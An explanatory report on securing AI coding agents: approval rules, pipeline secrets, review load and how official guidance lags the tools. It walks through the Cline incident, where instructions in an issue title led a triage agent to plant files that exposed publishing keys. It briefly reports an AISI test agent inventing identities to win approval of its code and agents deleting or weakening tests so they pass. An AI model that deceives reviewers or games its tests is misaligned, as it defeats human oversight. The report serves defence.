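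GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if someone asks Copilot to open a pull request, that person's approval doesn't count toward the required number. Mistral's arrangement doesn't need this rule because GitHub already stops people from approving their own pull requests. A company that creates a separate account for an agent, as the agencies' advice on separate identities suggests, has to add the rule itself.

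Approval rules also depend on separate accounts belonging to separate people. In AISI's July tests, an agent created several false identities to press for approval of its code, so a rule should count only approvals from people the team knows.

GitHub also signs Copilot's commits, and the commit messages link to the log of the agent's session. The signature shows that the commit came from Copilot and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show why the agent made the change, so a commit would still have a valid signature if the customer's email had led the agent to add a backdoor.

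### What the pipeline exposes before a merge

Branch protection keeps the agent's change out of the main branch until someone approves it, but the pipeline usually tests the change before then. It copies the branch onto another machine and runs the code there, including any tests the agent wrote. That machine may hold a token for the repository, passwords for other services and sometimes the keys for releasing software. Code in the branch may be able to read these while the tests run, so it could steal a key before a reviewer rejects the change.

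By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor. The pipeline doesn't start until someone with write access to the repository looks at the change and presses a button. GitHub tells that person to watch especially for edits to the files that define the pipeline, since an agent could use them to change what the pipeline does.

Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced. The agent then gets its test results sooner, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or read the pipeline's secrets. The billing company loses little by keeping the default, because the agent has already run the tests on its own machine and nobody would merge the repair before morning.

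If the company wants the pipeline to run at night, it can split the work into two jobs. The test job gets no release keys and only a read-only token, which lets it copy the code but not change it. The second job holds the release keys and runs only after a person has approved the merge. The test job may still need a password for the test database, but a thief would gain little from it if the database contains only invented customers.

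The table compares Copilot's defaults with those of Claude Code's cloud sessions, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Code on the web* and on its support pages.

| Step | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code cloud session |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the branch | The agent can push to one branch and can't run Git's push command itself | A proxy adds the GitHub credential, which never enters the virtual machine |
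| Opening the pull request | The agent opens a draft | The developer reviews the branch, then creates the pull request |
| Approving it | Neither the agent nor the requester can approve | The developer can't approve a pull request they created |
| Responding to comments | The agent never sees comments from people without write access | An optional auto-fix feature responds to review comments and failed tests |

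With Claude Code, a person opens the pull request from the branch, which suits an overnight run well. But the pipeline normally starts as soon as the developer opens the pull request under their own name, so they should first check the branch for changes to the pipeline files.

Auto-fix then lets the agent push more changes without being asked each time. The agent's replies to reviewers appear under the developer's username, though Anthropic labels them as coming from Claude Code. On a public project, a team using this feature needs to know whose comments can reach the agent.

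Copilot's filter on comments is stricter, but it checks who posted a comment, not who wrote the text in it. If the support worker who pasted the customer's email has write access, the email still reaches the agent. GitHub also removes HTML comments, but that would not help here because the email is visible text.

### The Cline incident

An agent can also work inside the build pipeline. Cline, which makes a popular open-source coding agent, added an agent to its pipeline on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent ran on Claude and could execute shell commands on the pipeline's machine, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

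Anthropic's default for this tool was safer. A November 2025 version of its *Security* page says that only people with write access can trigger the tool. Anthropic calls the setting that removes this limit a significant security risk and says it is suitable only for jobs with extremely limited permissions.

Cline had limited the job's permissions on GitHub so that the job could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The weakness was a shared cache, a store of files that pipeline jobs keep so that later jobs run faster. An outsider could put instructions in an issue's title, get the agent to run malicious code, and use that code to plant altered files in the cache. A nightly job that published a preview version of Cline loaded files from the same cache and held the publishing keys.

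The security researcher Adnan Khan adds in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that these keys could publish ordinary releases as well as previews. The extension stores linked each key to the publisher, and npm linked its key to a package that Cline used for both kinds of release. A stranger's bug report could therefore lead to a malicious update for every user.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its keys, but staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page they checked showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working keys. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all of them.

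On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, the autonomous agent that Singapore's CSA has warned about, on users' machines. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. Rizwan reports that the rest of the package was unchanged and that OpenClaw itself is not malicious. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counted about 4,000 downloads, so the number of affected machines may differ.

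Nobody has proved that the intruder got the token through the bug-sorting agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the agent the most obvious way in. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also describes this only as having "reportedly" happened. The flaw itself was real, since Khan reproduced the first step in a copy of the repository and Cline confirmed the rest.

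Human review of pull requests could not have stopped this attack, because the attack didn't require a pull request. No malicious code entered the main branch during the attack. Cline required maintainers to approve production releases, but this did not stop someone who already had a key from publishing directly to npm.

The Five Eyes guide recommends least privilege, which would have helped if Cline had applied it to the whole job. The agent didn't need a shell to label bug reports, and Rizwan writes that giving it one was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A team could still easily have thought it was following the guide's advice, because the agent's GitHub permissions were already narrow.

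Cline has since removed its AI sorting jobs and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing keys. Its pipeline no longer stores a long-lived npm token. Each new release has a signed record linking the package to the source commit and the pipeline run that produced it.

Such a record would have helped users spot the February release, because the intruder published it from outside the pipeline. It would not reveal altered files that entered the release job through the cache, since the pipeline would sign the resulting package as usual. Removing the cache from release jobs was therefore just as important.

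### Review at a company that doubled its output

In the morning, one of the developer's colleagues has to review the change the agent made overnight. *AI Insights* and much of the other guidance rely on this review, so it matters whether people have time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

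| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, although in their main estimate the researchers attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

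The percentages alone understate the increase in unreviewed code, because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the earlier figures all cover roughly the same months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

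The researchers treat these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A steady merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient. A team also has to notice a fault before it can undo the change, and fewer people were reading the code. Security flaws are especially easy to miss because a program with a flaw can work normally until someone attacks it. The study cannot establish whether the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch or whether flaws built up unseen.

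The study suggests that reviewers weren't approving AI-written code without scrutiny. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for the size of the change, those with the company's AI label were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. But across the company, changes received less review as the volume rose. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less strain on reviewers.

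### Who gets reviewed in open projects

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers a single private company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for pull requests that did show traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

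The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused most of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. This group was already getting less review than others, and agents seem to have made that habit worse.

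*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. About two thirds (67.5%) came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Projects accepted AI-assisted work from people with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than AI-assisted work from core members, but the opposite was true of pull requests made without AI.

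*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, though a study by He and colleagues found no such increase. The paper also cites a study that found people involved in a review were often directing the agent instead of independently judging its work. A log would show a human taking part either way, so even a high review rate can overstate how much independent checking takes place.

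OWASP also warns that a reviewer who expects a date fix will read the date function and skip the other files the agent changed, such as the pipeline's instructions. It calls this the most common review failure with coding agents, though it gives no figures. It adds that agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting or weakening them. The billing company could use a repository setting that requires named people to approve changes to sensitive files, and have the pipeline flag any deleted test.

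### When one agent approves another's work

AI review is an obvious way to relieve overloaded reviewers, and GitHub now lets it replace a human approval. By default, Copilot's review is a comment that doesn't count toward the required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced a preview of a setting that lets administrators make it count. Administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve, and a new commit cancels its approval.

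This may undo the protection of excluding the requester. GitHub still requires a person to merge the coding agent's pull request, but that person could be the developer who asked for the change. If the repository requires only one approval and Copilot gives it, no second person has to review the code. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention an exception for code that its own agent wrote. A team that turns on AI approval can still require a second person's review by requiring two approvals for agent-written changes, or it can limit Copilot's approvals to files such as documentation.

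Official advice is inconsistent on whether AI agents can approve a change. The British government's *AI Insights* requires human peer review. The Five Eyes guide lets several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, but it doesn't specify whether a merge is one. The date repair would need a human reviewer under the British text but might not under the Five Eyes guide, depending on how the company rates the risk of sending out wrong bills.

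OWASP says that AI approval is no substitute for human review. This is sound advice for code that handles money or passwords. But the company in the study by He and colleagues could not have followed it without hiring more reviewers or slowing down, and teams that lack the staff or time to follow such advice tend to approve pull requests silently.

### Who answers for a merged change

The British text *AI Insights* makes the developer solely responsible for the code, which is simple to apply when the developer accepted each suggestion. In the overnight run, however, one developer assigned the issue, an agent wrote the fix, and a colleague, who may have read the code more closely than the developer did, approved it. *AI Insights* does not specify which of the two people should be responsible for a fault.

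Britain's NCSC wants named people to be responsible for an agent in higher-risk work. That helps while the agent is running, but a company may discover a fault in the merged code a year later, when someone else manages the agent. It is unclear whether any agency has directly addressed who is responsible for an agent's change after the merge.

OWASP more specifically recommends that every AI-written change have a human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance. It also advises teams to record who approved the change and which tool and model version produced it. GitHub automatically names the requester as co-author, which provides much of this record, but the team still has to make that person the owner.

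Responsibility for scheduled work is harder to assign. GitHub lets teams create automations that start Copilot at set times or in response to events, and it attributes the resulting pull requests to the automation's creator. That person can't approve them, which preserves the two-person rule. But an automation can run for months after its creator stops monitoring it or leaves the company. The billing company should name a current owner for each automation and turn off any without one.

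An owner also needs time to read the work. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how closely, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. The billing company could let an AI reviewer approve corrections to its help pages but require a person to read anything that affects a bill. It could also limit how many pull requests its agents have open at once, so that they don't produce more overnight than reviewers can read the next day.

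## How far guidance trails the tools, and whether general principles fill the gap

Anthropic previewed Claude Code on 24 February 2025, and the six Five Eyes agencies released their joint guide to AI agents fourteen months and a week later. NCSC-NZ dates the guide 1 May 2026, but the NSA (2026) press release is dated 30 April, probably because New Zealand is most of a day ahead of Washington. Other start and end dates give very different delays.

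### Counting the months

Claude Code began as a limited research preview, so February 2025 is an early date for a "widely sold" coding agent. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex followed on 16 May, and GitHub's agent reached every paying Copilot subscriber by 25 September. The table gives the approximate number of months from each launch to the official texts closest to the subject.

| Official text | From Claude Code | From cloud Codex | From Copilot's agent |
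|---|---|---|---|
| CSA's draft on agents, with a coding example (October 2025) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| British NCSC's post on vibe coding (March 2026) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Five Eyes guide to agents (May 2026) | 14 | 11.5 | 7 |
| CSA's current text on agents (June 2026) | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Canadian guide to vibe coding (October 2026) | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| A text mainly about coding agents | Over 21 | Over 18 | Over 14 |

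No national agency appears to have published such a text by the start of December 2026, so the last row ends there. NIST's DevSecOps project is the most likely source of one.

Singapore has the best record in the table. Its draft named coding tools as a use case less than a month after GitHub's agent became available to every paying Copilot subscriber. Someone defending the agencies could also cite the few lines on extensions that BSI and ANSSI published in October 2024, before any of the three launches.

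Companies waited about 14 months for joint official advice on agents in general. Software teams that want official advice on coding agents have waited more than 21 months. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, a post for the security company Darktrace, writes that governance "is evolving alongside adoption rather than preceding it", which slightly overstates how well governance has kept up with coding agents.

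### What can change in fourteen months

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this horizon doubles roughly every four months.

If the horizon doubles every T months, a delay of d months multiplies it by 2^(d/T). For a 14-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the result is

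2^(14/4) = 2^3.5 ≈ 11.3.

The agents in use when the joint guide came out could therefore complete tasks about eleven times as long as those of early 2025.

The growth estimate is sensitive to both the doubling time and the length of the delay. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the growth about 28-fold. The slower 2019 to 2025 trend, with a doubling about every seven months, would make it fourfold. With a four-month doubling time and the seven-month delay measured from GitHub's release, growth would be only about 3.4-fold.

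Comparing two models gives a rough check on the doubling rate. METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. That twelvefold increase is somewhat more than the eightfold increase a four-month doubling would predict. But in March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

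A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily make an agent more dangerous. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and it may finish the others in much less than 12 hours, since the horizon measures how long the tasks take humans. The basic actions coding agents can take have changed much less than the length of the tasks they can complete, so advice from spring 2025 to keep production keys away from the agent would still be good.

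A developer who delegates one-hour tasks to a coding agent has a natural reason to check the work after each one. As agents become able to finish longer jobs, the developer can leave more decisions to them between checks, so guidance that assumes a person is following along protects less of the work.

### Low-risk tasks and everyday use

*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, the month of the joint guide, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is now old, and BSI and ANSSI assumed the same way of working in the advice they published that month.

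These figures are hard to reconcile with the Five Eyes advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Neither company has said how much of the code was sensitive, but four fifths of the software at a leading AI developer is very unlikely to be low-risk. However, both companies sell AI coding tools and reported their own figures, which do not show how much of the code came from unattended runs.

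Industry-wide figures are less informative about agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* cites research from February 2026 in which 92.6% of developers used an AI coding assistant at least once a month. That figure doesn't distinguish developers who accept an occasional suggestion from those who run ten agents overnight.

The agencies had reason to be cautious. IT Brew cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that exposed data, disrupted operations or cost money. The figure does not separate minor incidents from serious ones, so it cannot show whether companies would have been better off without agents.

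If a software company's security officer strictly enforced the low-risk rule, most of its programmers would lose a tool they use every day. Some would probably keep using it through private accounts, as BSI and ANSSI feared. A list of safe settings for important work would help the officer more than a rule that no longer fits how the company works.

### Why the guidance took so long

In the texts and reports discussed here, no agency explains the delay, so its causes have to be inferred from what the agencies did.

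Clearance among several governments is a plausible cause of the delay. Six agencies in five countries had to agree on the joint guide. Britain's NCSC, working alone, published its interim advice on 20 August 2026, 23 days after AISI discovered that its test agents had attacked real organisations. This comparison exaggerates the effect of clearance, because CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency had already been researching agents for some time and was working with partners on formal guidance. A formal text may also take longer because it covers more.

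Public consultation delays final guidance but can get advice to readers sooner. CSA's consultation lasted ten weeks, and the current version came almost eight months after the draft. Companies in Singapore could use the draft in the meantime. If the Five Eyes agencies had published a draft at a similar stage, software teams might have had joint advice months earlier, though some would have built their controls around passages that later changed.

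There is little evidence on whether agencies had too few people to write guidance. Chris Harris of DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, told IT Brew that the US government lacks the resources to help private companies at the necessary scale because it concentrates on protecting its own networks. He added that it can still share best practices, so his complaint is about hands-on help rather than writing guidance.

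In November 2026, agencies turned their attention to attackers who use AI agents. The FBI warned on 13 November about ARTEX, a tool that uses AI agents to break into networks, and CISA issued a broader alert on 30 November, according to MeriTalk. Britain's NCSC published an eight-point plan on 24 November, and Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* reports that the Swiss and Irish agencies gave similar advice within the same month.

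This was a reasonable priority. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, although it gave no total. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one intelligence firm had found such tools running on 8,105 internet hosts. Some of the specialists who understand attackers' agents would probably also write about coding agents, so one task may have displaced the other. But that is a guess, and the November alerts at most help explain why a text on coding agents was still missing in December, not why the delay lasted until May.

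The alerts also show that agencies can move fast. Darktrace, where Cunningham works, links ARTEX to attacks from at least August 2026, about three months before the FBI's warning. Speed was easier because CISA mostly recommended patching, strong authentication, least privilege and separated networks, which were all standard advice before ARTEX. Guidance on coding agents would need more new material, such as which files an agent must never edit.

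The lack of guidance specific to coding agents may also be partly deliberate. Agencies that want AI security handled within established frameworks, as NCSC-NZ and its partners do, have less reason to write a separate guide for each kind of agent.

### The case for general principles

A good deal of evidence supports the agencies' position. AI agents run on ordinary computers and use ordinary networks and keys. Separate databases and narrow credentials, both much older than language models, would have prevented or limited the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. Cunningham similarly writes that most of the controls in the NCSC's interim advice will be familiar to security teams, and that the new element is the kind of system they have to govern. Her employer sells monitoring for such systems, so it has an interest in the claim that they are new.

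In its November alert, quoted by MeriTalk, CISA likewise said that agentic attack tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. If old defences still work against agents that attack a network, they should also limit a company's own agent when it goes wrong inside the network.

General advice, such as the principle of least privilege, also stays valid longer as products change. A July 2026 guide that relied on Claude Code's old default would have been out of date within weeks, because Anthropic made auto mode the default in August. Six agencies could hardly approve a new edition every time a vendor changed a setting.

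Smaller organisations also benefit, because a company that already controls access, keeps logs and rehearses its incident response can extend those routines to agents without building a separate AI programme. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's NCSC, in guidance it published alongside the joint text, advises organisations to "start small" and apply their existing cyber hygiene and governance.

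### The choices that principles leave open

A developer setting up an agent has to choose specific files, addresses and approval settings, and two careful people can apply the same principle and choose differently. The principle of least privilege was sound in Cline's case, but it did not indicate that the agent's shell mattered more than its GitHub permissions.

Defaults are a harder case because many users never change them. The joint guide recommends that agents refer uncertain situations to people by default, but it does not define "uncertain", so a security officer cannot tell from the text whether Claude Code's auto mode complies.

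OWASP and NVIDIA already supply much of the missing detail. The table pairs some of their advice with the closest principle in the joint guide.

| Decision | Five Eyes guide | Advice written for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent change its own limits? | Agents must not modify their own privileges | NVIDIA: block changes to settings, hooks and rule files, even if the user approves |
| Which files can it reach? | Restrict access to the narrowest possible scope | NVIDIA: block writes outside the project; ideally allow outside reads only while the sandbox starts |
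| How long does an approval last? | Require approval where errors would be costly | NVIDIA: for one action; never save it for later |
| Which code changes need extra care? | Require human review of high-impact actions | OWASP: build scripts, container files, pipeline definitions and rule files |
| Which outside components can the pipeline use? | Keep an approved list of tools and versions | OWASP: name the exact commit, since the code behind a version tag can change |
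| Which secrets must stay out of the prompt? | Use controls against data loss that suit agents | OWASP: list key and password files in the AI tool's own exclusion file |

The right-hand column includes details that even a competent developer could miss. For example, many projects have a .gitignore file, which lists files that Git, the program that tracks their changes, should leave out. A developer may assume that the agent won't read a password file on this list. OWASP points out that the list affects only Git and that AI tools read files directly from the disk, which a developer could not work out from a principle about data loss.

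NVIDIA similarly wants a developer to give fresh approval each time an agent edits a sensitive file, such as the shell startup file .zshrc, whose commands run automatically whenever the developer opens a terminal. If the harness remembers the approval for a legitimate edit, hidden instructions could later make the agent add malicious code to the file without asking again, and that code would run outside the sandbox. For the most sensitive files, NVIDIA prefers a company-wide ban on edits that no individual can override.

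NVIDIA arranges its controls in four tiers. The first bans access to critical files outside the project. The second lets the agent work freely inside the project, except on configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions that the work requires, such as reading one key, and the fourth requires a person's approval for everything else. During the overnight billing run, no one is awake to approve anything, so the fourth tier amounts to a refusal. The developer would have to add the package source and the test database to the exceptions before going home.

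### Private advice and official advice

NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when companies use more agents and worry less about them. Its emphasis on reducing approval requests suits that interest, although Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts independently supports it. But NVIDIA also names several isolation tools from other makers, such as macOS Seatbelt and gVisor, and its strictest rules make agents less convenient to use. Its commercial interest is a better reason to check what the article leaves out than to doubt its advice. The article excludes the risks of wrong or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility, so a team that followed it perfectly could still merge a backdoor.

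OWASP fills that gap with advice on reviewing code and on tricks that human reviewers cannot see, such as invisible characters and characters that change the order in which text appears. OWASP has no agent to sell, but its cheat sheet mostly lists things to do and avoid, with little evidence of how well each one works and little guidance on which to do first. A small team could not adopt all of it in a week, and would have to decide for itself that keys and network access come before checks for invisible characters.

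Security consultancies have also begun to supply specific advice. In July 2026, NCC Group published a white paper on versions of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex that developers run on their own machines. The white paper tries to separate behaviour that vendors intend from real security flaws, according to *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026). Operators need to know the difference because a vendor will normally fix a flaw but leave intended behaviour alone, however risky it is for a particular company.

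Private sources therefore cover most of the technical ground, and their advice can change as fast as the products, but they lack official standing. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* says companies had struggled to secure agents because they lacked neutral frameworks, and that the joint guide filled this gap and signalled higher government expectations. An agency's advice can help a developer persuade a manager to accept a slower, safer setup when a chipmaker's article may not. After a breach, a court or insurer is also likely to give the agency's text more weight.

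The agencies could lend some of that standing to the detailed advice without writing it all themselves. Their guide already refers readers to OWASP's catalogues of AI risks for threat modelling, so adding a reference to OWASP's coding advice would be a small change. They would have to review that advice regularly, since OWASP can change it without asking them. Alternatively, a single agency could publish a short annex, with an expiry date, that lists tested settings for the most popular agents, much as Britain's NCSC published interim advice ahead of its formal guidance. If the annex expired without being updated, readers would at least know that the settings needed checking again.

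Even if agencies published guidance faster, companies would still take time to act on it. According to Help Net Security, a draft Cloud Security Alliance document says one of the hardest problems is that buying processes are too slow to adopt a new defence within two to four weeks. The document is about defending against attackers' agents, but a programmer who needs a new sandbox may face the same purchasing department. Many of the settings in the table are free, so a team can apply them to tonight's run while it waits for the rest.
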